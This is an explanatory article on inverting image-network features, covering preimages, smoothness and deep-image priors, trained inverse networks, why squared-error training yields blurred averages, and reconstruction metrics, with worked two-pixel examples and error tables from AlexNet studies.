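# Feature inversion in deep networks and the errors it introduces

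## What does it mean to invert a layer of a deep network?

Feature inversion is a method for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher runs a photograph through a network, records the numbers one layer produces, and tries to rebuild the photograph from those numbers alone. The rebuilt picture gives an idea of what the layer kept. Researchers had already looked for inputs that produce a given output in early neural networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the idea to modern image classifiers and asked how much of an image can be reconstructed from its encoding. The rebuilt picture depends on the reconstruction method as well as on the layer. If a dog's fur comes back as a brown smear, the layer may have dropped the fur's texture, or the method may have failed to recover it.

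### Networks, features and inverters

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The usual version of ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this work, has 1,000 classes. The classifier is a chain of simpler steps called layers, and the numbers a layer produces for an image are called the layer's activations.

*How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps of a convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under each one. Rectification, or ReLU, keeps the positive sums and sets the negative ones to zero. Max-pooling then keeps the largest number in each small block, typically two by two, and drops the rest. Fully connected layers near the end combine the results into one score per class (a "logit"),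 and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch by a vector, and mixes information between the vectors in steps called attention. Many vision transformers have one extra vector, the class embedding, and *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) points out that only this vector goes on to the classification layers. Inverting the class embedding is therefore a different problem from inverting all the patch vectors, even at the same depth.

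The *encoder* is the network from the pixels up to the chosen layer, and the *features* are that layer's activations for one image. An *inverter* is any procedure that turns features into an image. It can be a search that adjusts pixels until the image's features match the given ones, or a second network, as in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025), where a reconstructor learns to approximate the inverse of a frozen encoder. In the standard problem, the inverter gets no information about the image except its features. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) also uses the original image's activations in earlier layers.

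A *preimage* is any image that the encoder maps to the given features. The original image is always a preimage. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) writes the condition as F(x\*) = F(x), where F is the network up to some layer, x is the original and x\* is the preimage. An *invariance* is a change to the image that does not affect the features. The *prior* is whatever the inverter assumes about images before it receives the features, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

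Two other techniques produce similar-looking pictures. Activation maximisation synthesises an image that excites one chosen neuron as strongly as possible, so there is no original to recover (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*). Attacks on private training data try to recover what a network's weights retain from training, whereas feature inversion tries to recover what a layer retains of its current input image. These attacks are often called "model inversion", but *Patch Rebirth* (2025) uses that term for synthesising an image to fit a class label.

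### An encoder with two pixels

Suppose an encoder adds the two pixels of an image, written (left, right). The image (3,1) then has the code 4. So does every other pair that sums to 4, such as (2,2), (4,0) and (1,3), including fractional pairs if pixel values need not be whole numbers. Brightening one pixel and darkening the other by the same amount is an invariance of this encoder, because the code keeps the sum of the pixels but not their difference.

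Now suppose that the data contain only the images (3,1) and (1,3), in equal numbers. An inverter with this fact built in can rule out (2,2) and (4,0), but it cannot determine which of the remaining two was the original. Both have the code 4, so each still has probability one half. A bigger inverter or more training data would not change that.

If 90% of the data were (3,1), an inverter that always output (3,1) would be right 90% of the time. It would look like a good inverter, but its success would come entirely from the prior, because the code would still carry no information about which pixel was brighter.

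### Why real encoders map many images to the same features

Pooling is the operation most like the toy encoder. Max pooling outputs 5 for a block with the values 5, 2, 1 and 0, and also for a block of four fives. A pooled layer can still be invertible, because many overlapping filters may have measured the same pixels before pooling. In *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations*, Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013) derived conditions under which a layer with filters, rectification and pooling has an inverse, and confirmed in experiments on handwritten digits and small image patches that pooling layers can be inverted.

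Rectification loses information by replacing negative values with zero. A layer computes y = ReLU(Ax + b), where x holds the pixels, A the weights and b a set of constants. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) treats each output as a condition on x. A positive output gives an equation, because the corresponding entry of Ax + b must have that value. A zero gives only an inequality, because the entry could have been zero or any negative number. If the equations determine every pixel, there is one preimage; otherwise there is usually a whole region of them. In a network with 100 neurons in its first layer, Behrmann and colleagues turned a handwritten "3" into a "6" and into a "4" without changing any of that layer's features.

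*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proves that a rectified layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to give every possible input distinct features. For a single pixel x, ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so recovering every possible x takes a second output, ReLU(−x). Twice as many outputs is enough only if the weights are well chosen. For large layers with random Gaussian weights, the threshold is between 3.4 and 10.5 times as many outputs as inputs. A narrower layer can still give distinct features to all the images in some smaller set, and natural photographs are a much smaller set than all arrays of pixels.

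Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) note in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that once two images have the same features in a strictly feedforward network, no later layer can separate them. The set of images that share a given image's features, called preimages, can therefore grow with depth but never shrink. By the last layer there are very many, since an ImageNet classifier reduces the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels to 1,000 scores.

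Training does not prevent this as long as the network predicts the right label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built a classifier in which every step can be reversed. They combined the 1,000 class scores of one picture with the remaining final-layer values of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second picture but had exactly the class probabilities of the first. To check whether this happened only in reversible networks, they searched for such images in an ordinary network, ResNet-152, and got nearly the same result. They attributed much of the problem to cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, because it does not reward a network for representing everything in the image that bears on its class.

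A classifier can keep all the information about its input until its final projection onto the classes. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) trained a network, *i-RevNet*, that is invertible up to that point. Its top guess was wrong on 24.7% of ImageNet test images, the same as a standard ResNet, but it needed 181 million parameters to the ResNet's 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters was wrong on 26.7%.

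Even there, inversion is delicate, because different images can have *nearly* the same features. Behrmann and colleagues distinguish invariance, where the features are identical, from what they call robustness, where they differ by at most some small ε. If the toy encoder added a thousandth of the difference between the pixels to their sum, (3,1) would have the code 4.002 and (1,3) would have 3.998. The exact codes distinguish the two images, but both codes round to 4.00 at two decimals. The i-RevNet has this problem on a large scale, since small changes to its features along many directions produce large changes in the image.

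Some layers can be inverted much more faithfully than others. *Readout Representation* (2025) perturbed the features of VGG19, a convolutional classifier, and found that reconstructions from early to middle layers stayed faithful even under substantial perturbation, although its inverter also used a prior of its own. For text, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states in standard decoder-only language models. But prompts are discrete, and an encoder that compresses continuous pixel values into fewer numbers can have no such guarantee.

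### Where a difference from the original can come from

Suppose the original was (3,1) and the inverter returns something else. There are three possible sources of the difference.

The features may lack the detail. The code 4 does not contain the difference between the pixels, so an inverter can recover it only by luck. The error that remains even with the best possible inverter is called the *representation loss*.

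An inverter may miss detail that the features contain. For example, if it returns (2,1), the sum is wrong even though the code specified it exactly. The search may have stopped too early, or the inverse network may have had too little training. A better inverter would remove this error, so it counts as *inverter error*.

Or the inverter may have made the detail up. If it returns (1,3), the sum is right, but the bright right-hand pixel is *invented content* because nothing in the code supports it. Invented content can still be correct. If the inverter had returned (3,1), the bright left-hand pixel would also have come from the prior, but a comparison with the original would have found no error. This makes it harder to judge a layer by how good its reconstructions look.

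### How researchers score a reconstruction

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. An image that is roughly right everywhere can have a low MSE even if it is blurry. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives blurring as a well-known example of a change that is large to a viewer but small in squared pixel distance.

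Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed the structural similarity index, SSIM, as an alternative to counting visible errors. *DSSIM* (2022) lays out the computation. At each position a small window on one image meets the same window on the other, and three factors are multiplied together: one compares mean brightness, one compares contrast, and one, "structure", measures whether the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The average over all positions is the score, and 1 means identical. With μ for the means, σ² for the variances and σ₁₂ for the covariance of the two windows, and without the small constants that keep the denominators away from zero, each window's score is

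SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ · 2σ₁₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂²)(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

The toy images make one window each. Against the original (3,1), the scores are:

| Returned image | Its code | MSE (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| (2,2) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,3) | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| (2,1) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.77 |

The flat grey (2,2) has a lower MSE on average than a guess between (3,1) and (1,3). Grey always scores 1, while guessing averages 2. Under SSIM, both strategies average zero. The image in the last row, (2,1), is the only one in the table with the wrong code, but it scores better on both measures than two images with the right code because its brighter pixel is on the correct side. An image can therefore be closer to the original than another while matching its features less well. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose to measure error between features for this reason. They wanted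 images that differ from the original but share its features.

*Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that SSIM can give unintuitive and sometimes undefined results. It also notes that SSIM's definition doesn't specify a colour space. Two researchers can therefore get different values for the same pair of colour images.

Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares activations instead of pixels. *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes it as feeding both images through a trained classifier, taking the activations at several layers, scaling each channel by a learned weight, computing the difference, averaging it over the image and summing over the layers. A lower score means the images are more similar. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them on which of two distorted patches was closer to a reference, and found that deep features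 agreed with people far better than SSIM did. Images with the right edges and textures score better on LPIPS, and blurred images score worse. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, a size chosen to keep attention on low-level similarity, so the judgements provide little evidence about whether a whole scene has kept its meaning. Using one classifier's features to grade an image made from another's is also somewhat circular, especially when the inverter was trained on a similar loss.

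SSIM and LPIPS can give conflicting results about which reconstructions are better, so quoting only one can mislead. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports both for its reconstructions from a ResNet-50. On ImageNet, SSIM is 0.417 and LPIPS is 0.430. On CIFAR-100, which has much smaller images, SSIM is better at 0.676, but LPIPS is much worse at 0.854.

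The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images, rather than each reconstruction with its original. An Inception classifier turns every image into a feature vector, and FID measures how far apart the two sets are in the mean and covariance of those vectors. Outputs score well if they collectively resemble a set of real photographs. In the toy data, an inverter that returned (1,3) for every (3,1) and (3,1) for every (1,3) would be wrong every time but have an FID of zero, the best possible score.

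## How is an image found by optimising its pixels, and what does the prior add?

The simplest way to invert features is to search over pixel values, which needs no training. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a classifier this way. Many images fit the features about equally well, so the result also depends on a hand-written prior, the starting noise and the optimiser.

### The search, step by step

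Let F₀ be the features of the original image. The search then runs as follows.

1. Fill an image x with random noise.
2. Run x through the encoder F and measure the squared distance between its features and F₀. Divide by the squared length of F₀, so that layers with large and small activations are on the same scale. A perfect match scores 0, and an image with all-zero features scores 1.
3. Add one penalty for extreme pixel values and another for large differences between neighbouring pixels.
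4. Work backwards through the network (backpropagation) to find how the total would change if each pixel changed slightly. These slopes make up the gradient.
5. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the total, and return to step 2.

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a few hundred steps at a fixed step size, then divided the step size by ten and continued until the search settled. Each step also included 90% of the previous one. This standard technique, called momentum, speeds up the search where successive gradients agree.

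The total that the search tries to lower is

E(x) = ‖F(σx) − F₀‖² / ‖F₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x).

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The constant σ is the average length of a natural training image, treated as a list of pixel values. It lets x have a length of about 1 while the encoder receives pixels in their usual range. R_α, the penalty on extreme values, raises each pixel's absolute difference from the mean to the power α = 6 and sums the results, so ordinary values add almost nothing to the penalty and extreme ones add a lot. R_V is the smoothness penalty. The weights λ_α and λ_V set how much each penalty counts.

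The two-pixel encoder that adds its pixels shows what the penalties are for. Suppose the code is 4. Without a penalty, the gradient is the same for both pixels because they affect the sum equally. A search that starts at (1,0) therefore adds 1.5 to each pixel and ends at (2.5,1.5), while one that starts at (0,1) ends at (1.5,2.5). Both images have the right code, and only the starting noise determines which pixel is brighter. With a penalty on the difference between the pixels, both searches end at (2,2). This grey image is a result of the prior, since all three images match the code equally well.

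### The smoothness penalty

For one colour channel, with x_{i,j} as the pixel in row i and column j, the penalty is

R_V(x) = Σ_{i,j} [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^(β/2).

The square brackets compare each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below. The penalties for the three colour channels are added together.

With β = 1 this is *total variation*, a common penalty in image restoration. A rise in brightness from 0 to 10 along a row then adds 10 to the penalty, whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of 1, so total variation allows sharp edges. It also caused bright or dark "spikes" when Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted layers that sample the image sparsely, for example after pooling. The features fix the brightness at the sampled positions, and a tiny dot matches it with the smallest penalty because its outline is short. With β = 2 the single jump adds 100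 and the ten small steps still add 10, so the optimisation spreads changes out. This removes the spikes but makes edges look washed out. Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted this and used β = 2, though they noted in 2016 that the penalty is then strictly a quadratic norm and no longer total variation.

They wanted a *natural preimage*, an image that has the right features and also looks like a photograph. They gave two reasons for this restriction. A classifier learns from photographs, so its behaviour on arbitrary arrays of pixels is unspecified and of little interest. The prior can also fill in some of the low-level detail that the layer has discarded. This detail makes the picture easier to read, but it is invented, and the smoothness of a sky in a reconstruction may come from R_V.

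### What stronger smoothing does

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the method on a close copy of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones (fc6 to fc8). They inverted 100 ImageNet validation images from every layer, at three values of λ_V. They measured the re-encoding error, which is the distance between the target features and the features of the reconstruction, and divided it by the average distance between the features of two different photographs in the set. An error of 10% means that the reconstruction's features are a tenth as far from the target features as another photograph's typically are.

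| Layer | λ_V = 0.5 | λ_V = 5 | λ_V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | **10.0%** | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| pool1 | **21.9%** | 30.3% | 54.1% |
| conv2 | **12.4%** | 20.0% | 39.7% |
| pool2 | 15.5% | **18.2%** | 32.7% |
| conv3 | 14.5% | **14.4%** | 25.6% |
| conv4 | 14.9% | **13.3%** | 23.3% |
| conv5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | **25.7%** |
| pool5 | 16.6% | 15.5% | **19.0%** |
| fc6 | 12.4% | 14.2% | **18.6%** |
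| fc7 | 12.8% | 15.4% | **17.1%** |
| fc8 | 5.3% | 5.9% | **8.5%** |

Bold type marks the setting that Mahendran and Vedaldi chose for each layer's pictures.

At conv1, the strongest penalty quadruples the error because it removes the small coloured edges that the layer responds to. This over-smoothing is an inverter error, and it would occur even with a two-pixel encoder that returned both pixels unchanged. If the loss is the plain squared distance and the penalty is half the squared difference between the pixels, the total for the original (3,1) is lowest at (2.5,1.5), which has half the contrast, even though the features specify the contrast exactly.

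At fc8 the error is low at every setting, but the images are far from the originals because the search has only 1,000 outputs to match. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty for the last layers, the features still matched very well, but the images barely resembled photographs. With the strong penalty, object parts were recognisable but the features matched somewhat less well.

They chose the settings partly by eye, to get pictures that people could interpret. In their 2016 follow-up, they checked this preference with 13 volunteers, who saw pairs of reconstructions and picked the one whose content was easier to understand, not the one that was more accurate. At all four layers tested, some regularisation (the general name for such penalties) did better than none, and strong regularisation did best for very deep layers.

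In a well-known result from the 2014 experiment, reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked photographically faithful but grew fuzzier with depth. The penalty was also set higher for deeper layers, rising tenfold at pool2 and tenfold again at conv5, so some of the extra blur may come from the prior.

At conv4 and pool5, the error is slightly higher with the weakest smoothness penalty than with the middle one. A search that always found the best image would normally match the features at least as well with a weaker penalty, so the optimiser most likely stopped at a worse image than it could have reached.

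### Why the deepest layers return several copies of a bird

When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a photograph of a flamingo from the last two layers, they got several copies of the bird and its parts, at different positions and sizes. They found the same in 2016 with a spoonbill and a monkey in VGG-VD, a deeper classifier. Some parts were also enlarged, such as the monkey's eye, which was about 20% bigger than in the original.

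They concluded that the deepest layers represent the original and a scramble of its parts as equivalent. Several observations support attributing the scrambling to the encoder. Pooling discards exact positions, and training rewards a classifier equally whether a flamingo is on the left or the right. The scrambled images have features close to the target, and at most layers, with suitable settings, the network gave more than 80% of reconstructions the same label as the original. The enlargement was typical of VGG-VD and less common in the other networks. Since all the networks were inverted with the same method, that difference probably comes from the encoder.

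The inverter could also produce copies. R_V compares only adjacent pixels, so it penalises a second head no more than any other patch with the same contrast, and nothing else in the objective limits a bird to one head. A search from noise can also start to form a beak in several places at once, and removing one of them later may require passing through images with a worse score. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the unnatural look of inversions from AlexNet's fully connected layers to the limited prior.

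Both explanations may be right, because they concern different claims. The scrambled pictures are good evidence that the encoder gives nearly the same features to many scattered flamingo parts as to one flamingo, but much weaker evidence that the features do not record the flamingo's position. Perhaps only one position fits the features among images with a single intact bird, and a smoothness penalty cannot restrict the search to such images. Moving the bird within an ordinary photograph and measuring how much the features change would be a more direct test, and it does not require an inverter.

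### Patterns that match the features but look like noise

Without a strong prior, optimising pixels tends to produce high-frequency patterns that have the intended effect on the network but mean nothing to a viewer. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes them as adversarial patterns that exploit quirks of one model and transfer poorly to others.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) reconstructed photographs from the features of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. Starting from plain grey, they adjusted pixels until the image's CLIP features pointed in nearly the same direction as those of a photograph. Standard CLIP gave only noise, but the same search on a version fine-tuned to resist adversarial changes produced images with the right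 content.

This comparison is informative because the fine-tuning penalises any difference between the original CLIP's features for a clean image and the new encoder's features for a slightly altered copy. The new features therefore stay close to the old ones, which probably held much of the same content. The noisy reconstructions reflect a real property of standard CLIP, which assigns photograph-like features to some noise patterns, but they do not show that its features lack the photograph's content.

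Researchers have several ways to suppress such patterns without changing the encoder. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi added *jitter*, which shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so that a pattern persists only if it works at several positions. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) searches for an image that fits a text prompt, applying a random alteration at every step and raising the resolution from 64 to 128 to 224 pixels as the search proceeds. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* uses a technique from *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), which adjusts a stack of images at different resolutions, the smallest 8 by 8 pixels, and adds them together after enlarging them all to full size. Broad shapes then have their own adjustable values instead of having to emerge from thousands of separate pixels. All of these techniques are priors, even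 though none appears in the objective as a penalty on the finished image.

### Starting points and local minima

The encoder's layers make the objective non-convex, so it can have many separate low points. A search that moves only downhill may end in a local minimum, an image that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere.

To test whether the search gets stuck, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of 24 images from 24 different noise patterns. They reasoned that differences between the results should reflect the encoder's invariances and not a stuck search. Except at the strongest regularisation, the errors for one image had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, so most starts led to about equally good matches. This doesn't show that those matches are near the best possible, because all 24 searches could get stuck at an error of 15%. The exception matters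 because they used the strongest regularisation for the deepest layers, where the repeated parts appear.

The effect of the search is easier to see with HOG, a descriptor that predates deep learning and counts the edge directions in each small cell of an image. HOGgle, an existing trained inverter, had an average error of 66% on HOG features. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pixel search cut this to 28%. Both methods inverted the same features, so at least 38 percentage points of HOGgle's error came from the inverter.

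When they changed HOG to share each edge between the two nearest directions, the error fell to 11%. They took this as a sign that some representations are easier to invert than others. Standard HOG assigns each edge to a single direction, and this assignment changes in jumps, so the gradient doesn't show that rotating an edge slightly would move it into the right bin. The lower error may mean that the modified HOG keeps more of the image, or only that it is easier to optimise.

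Many inverted images had large green areas. The smoothness penalty is an unlikely cause, because it treats all colour channels alike and the green remained when Mahendran and Vedaldi gradually removed the penalty. They also found green in inversions of ten more images that had no green patches, and in inversions of a network trained on photographs of places. They concluded that the network was responsible, but they used the same optimiser throughout, so a different inverter would test this claim better.

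### A prior made from an untrained network

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, removed the smoothness penalty and changed what the search adjusts. They took a convolutional network g that outputs an image, gave it random weights θ, and fed it a fixed block of random noise z. The search then adjusts the weights instead of the pixels:

θ* = argmin_θ ‖F(g_θ(z)) − F₀‖², and the reconstruction is x* = g_θ*(z).

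Here "argmin" means the weights that minimise the distance. The generator never trains on a collection of images. Each inversion starts again from random weights and takes several minutes on a graphics processor.

The generator acts as a prior because it learns some images much faster than others. The default version has about two million weights, more than ten times the number of pixel values in an AlexNet input, and can reproduce almost any image, including white noise. Ulyanov and colleagues trained it to copy a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and white noise. It fitted the first two far sooner than the last two. A search stopped after a limited number of steps therefore tends to return an image with the regularities of a photograph. On a JPEG-compressed picture, the generator had recovered most of the image without the blocky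 compression marks after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps it had copied the marks as well.

The preference comes from the architecture. A convolutional generator applies the same filters at every position, so distant patches of its output tend to resemble each other. When Ulyanov and colleagues used the method to fill holes in photographs, it extended the surrounding textures into the gaps. Deeper generators filled the holes better, and adding shortcuts between early and late layers made the results much worse. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) relates untrained networks to older methods that rely on broad properties of images, such as smoothness, and treats both the architecture and the optimisation procedure as part of the prior.

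*Readout Representation*, which uses this prior to invert perturbed features, also tests the prior alone by having the generator reproduce a noisy image without an encoder. The output was close to the clean original as long as the noisy image was within a correlation distance (one minus the correlation) of about 0.32 from that original. An inverter with this prior can therefore remove some noise without using information from the features.

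Ulyanov and colleagues inverted AlexNet features with the deep image prior, the smoothness penalty and a trained inverse network, and compared the results by eye, without error figures. The deep image prior gave much clearer pictures than the smoothness penalty, especially at fc6 and fc7, where the penalty left noisy images and the deep image prior often gave recognisable ones. The encoder was the same, so the noise was largely inverter error. Ulyanov and colleagues also argued that the deep image prior avoids the bias of a trained inverter because it has no training set. However, it is biased towards repeated texture, so a repeated pattern in one of its inversions could come from the generator.

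### Blank images from CLIP

The deep image prior works better with some encoders than others. *Readout Representation* reports that, across the layers of a large CLIP model, reconstructions were unstable and often came out as a single flat colour. On their own, these pictures could make it seem that CLIP discards nearly everything about an image.

That conclusion would require the blank image and the photograph to have the same features at some layer. CLIP's final output would then also be the same for both, so CLIP could match the photograph to a caption no better than it matches a blank. The flat colour is therefore almost certainly the result of a failed search, and running it back through the encoder should reveal a large re-encoding error. The same work reports accurate recovery from CLIP's lower layers, even after the features had been perturbed, which would be impossible if those layers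 had discarded the image.

The cause of the collapse is unclear. The learning rate may be responsible, since Ulyanov and colleagues found that the result can depend heavily on it when filling holes in images. The generator may also be poorly suited to CLIP's gradients. *Readout Representation* compares the deep image prior with plain pixel optimisation only on VGG19, so it cannot separate these possibilities for CLIP.

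A different inverter recovers much more of the image from the same kind of encoder. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) inverted the output of CLIP's image encoder for 100 ImageNet photographs, using a diffusion model (a trained image generator) as the prior. CLIP was much easier to invert than an image classifier at the same depth, and the paper suggests that CLIP keeps more of the original image because it has to work for many tasks. The diffusion model may have supplied some of the detail itself, so we can't tell from the reconstructions how much CLIP stores.

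## Why do trained inverse networks return blurred and grey images?

Pixel optimisation starts from scratch for every image. The alternative is to train a second network on many photographs and their features, so that it can turn any features into an image in a single pass. These trained inverters recover colours and positions that pixel optimisation loses, but their pictures are blurred and often greyish. Much of the blur and greyness comes from training the network to minimise squared error. When several images fit the same features, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average.

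### One network for each layer

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Convolutional Networks with Convolutional Networks*, inverted a close copy of AlexNet. They ran the ImageNet training photographs through it, recorded the features, and trained a separate network for each layer to return the photograph. AlexNet's own weights stayed fixed. (Other inverters work module by module, undoing one stage of the encoder at a time.)

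The inverter for fc8, the last layer, receives 1,000 class scores. Three fully connected layers turn them into 4,096 numbers, which the network rearranges into a grid of 4 by 4 positions with 256 values each. Five *up-convolutional* layers then each double the width and height, producing a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. An up-convolutional layer inserts zeros between its input values and slides a filter over the result to fill the gaps. The inverters for AlexNet's convolutional layers start with convolutions instead of fully connected layers, since those features already lie on a grid.

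Training looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ_i ‖x_i − G(F(x_i); w)‖²,

where x_i is a training photograph, F(x_i) its features and G the inverter. Pixel optimisation compares features with features, whereas this objective compares images with images. The encoder only supplies the inputs, so the inverter never needs its gradients. Dosovitskiy and Brox could therefore also invert local binary patterns (LBP), an older image descriptor that is not differentiable. Once trained, an inverter took about 5 milliseconds per image, against the 6 seconds that Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported for their search. It has no hand-written smoothness penalty either, because it learns its prior from the training photographs.

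### What came back from AlexNet's last layers

Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals but lost fine detail with depth. Quality dropped sharply between conv5 and fc6, the first fully connected layer. Even at fc8, the blurred images had roughly the right colours, with large objects in roughly the right places.

To test whether the features encode an object's position, Dosovitskiy and Brox moved an object around in an image and inverted the features of each version. Reconstructions from fc6 followed the object precisely, and those from fc8 followed it roughly. The features are the inverter's only input, so its output can't follow the object unless the features change as the object moves. AlexNet's last layers therefore contain some information about position, even though Mahendran and Vedaldi found that a pixel search can match them closely with an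 image full of repeated, scattered flamingo parts.

In a second test, Dosovitskiy and Brox used a photograph of a red apple and copies recoloured green and blue. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, the published version of their work, reports that AlexNet classified the red apple as a "pomegranate" with probability 0.93, the green one as a "Granny Smith apple" with 0.99, and the blue one as a "croquet ball" with 0.96. The fc8 inverter returned the right colour for all three.

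The name of the top class might explain some of this, since Granny Smiths are green. So Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted two altered versions of each fc8 vector, one that kept only the five largest scores and one that set those five to zero. The picture depended little on the top five scores and much more on the other 995. They concluded that most of the information about the image is in the small probabilities AlexNet assigns to the other classes. This conclusion applies to probabilities as well as scores because the softmax function preserves all the differences between the scores.

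However, this comparison sets 5 numbers against 995, so it doesn't show that a small score is more informative than a large one. Zero is also an ordinary value for a class score, not a neutral one, and the inverter wasn't trained on vectors like these, so a bad picture may only mean that the altered vector was unfamiliar. Stronger evidence comes from fc6, where an altered vector still gave a good picture. When Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every non-zero value in fc6 with the same constant, the reconstruction hardly changed. The inverter must therefore get nearly everything it uses from which units are active, and little from how active they are. Setting a random half of the values to zero damaged the reconstruction much more than setting the smallest half to zero.

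### Why squared error leads to an average

Take a fixed set of features and look at one pixel. Among the images that could have produced these features, the pixel has various values x, with average m. If the inverter returns the value r, its expected squared error is

E[(x − r)²] = E[(x − m)²] + (m − r)².

The cross term 2(m − r)·E[x − m] drops out because deviations from the mean average to zero. The first term on the right is the variance of the pixel, which does not depend on r. The second is zero when r = m. The same holds for every pixel, so the best possible output is the *posterior mean*, the pixel-by-pixel average of all compatible images, weighted by how likely each image is in the data. Dosovitskiy and Brox call it the expected pre-image and say that their networks estimate it.

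Under squared error, the variance term is the representation loss, and any distance between r and m is inverter error.

In the toy example with (3,1) and (1,3) equally common, an inverter that returns (a,b) for the code 4 has an expected squared error of

½[(3−a)² + (1−b)²] + ½[(1−a)² + (3−b)²] = 2 + (a−2)² + (b−2)².

Training minimises the squared error, which is lowest at (2,2), a flat grey image that never occurs in the data. The error there is 2 when summed over both pixels, so the mean squared error is 1.

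Training reaches this average through small updates, without computing it explicitly. The network receives the code 4 with the target (3,1), then with the target (1,3), and each update moves its output a little towards the latest target until it settles in between. Two different photographs rarely have exactly the same features, but a network of limited size gives similar outputs for similar features, so it averages over near matches too.

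### Blur, grey and typical colours

Suppose the features show that a dark region meets a light one, but leave four equally likely positions for the edge. With dark as 0 and light as 1, each possible image jumps straight from 0 to 1, but their average climbs through 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which looks like a blurred edge. Averaging damages fine texture more. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, a follow-up by Dosovitskiy and Brox, gives the example of zebra stripes, where a plain grey patch is half as far from the correct stripes, in Euclidean distance, as the same stripes shifted by one stripe width.

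Averaging also explains why reconstructions from fc7 and fc8 tend to look symmetrical. Dosovitskiy and Brox infer from this symmetry that these layers are largely invariant to mirroring. If the features are nearly the same for an animal facing left and one facing right, the posterior mean blends the two images, just as averaging (3,1) and its mirror image (1,3) gives (2,2).

Averaging also makes colours greyer. If an object is equally likely to be pure red, pure green or pure blue, the average is a dark grey. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), which trains networks to colour black-and-white photographs, notes that the mean of several plausible colours tends to be greyish and may itself be implausible.

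If the features identify the object and most objects of that kind have the same colour, the average is a typical colour instead of grey. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw both outcomes when they inverted three older descriptors: LBP, HOG and SIFT, which also describes local edge directions. They computed all three from greyscale copies, so the features contained no colour, but they trained the inverters to return the colour originals. Sky, sea, grass and trees often came back in the right colours, although those colours were still invented content. The inverters left some areas grey, for example on people, and occasionally produced a wrong colour.

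Changing a property of the original image can show whether the inverse network recovers that property from the features or fills it in from its prior. The inverter for HOG, which normalises away brightness, reproduced the overall brightness of images correctly. But when Dosovitskiy and Brox made the input ten times brighter or darker, the reconstruction hardly changed, so the brightness must have come from the prior and the other content of the image. In the fc8 reconstructions, the colour of the apple did change with the original, so the fc8 features do depend on colour.

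Blur depends on the data as well as on how invariant the features are, so Dosovitskiy and Brox are only partly right to treat it as a measure of invariance. If 90% of the toy images are (3,1), the posterior mean for the code 4 is (2.8,1.2), which has 80% of the original contrast, even though the encoder is unchanged. A sharp reconstruction may therefore come from a sharp prior.

### Two different pictures from the same features

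When inverting AlexNet's deep layers, pixel optimisation gives sharper images with the wrong colours and misplaced parts, while the trained inverter gives blurred images with roughly correct colours and positions. The follow-up paper compares their errors, each again expressed as a percentage of the average distance between two photographs. That distance is between pixel values for the image error and between features for the feature error.

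| Layer | Pixel optimisation: image error | Pixel optimisation: feature error | Trained inverter: image error |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 (pooled) | 71% | 19% | 35% |
| fc6 | 80% | 19% | 51% |
| fc7 | 82% | 16% | 56% |
| fc8 | 84% | 9% | 58% |

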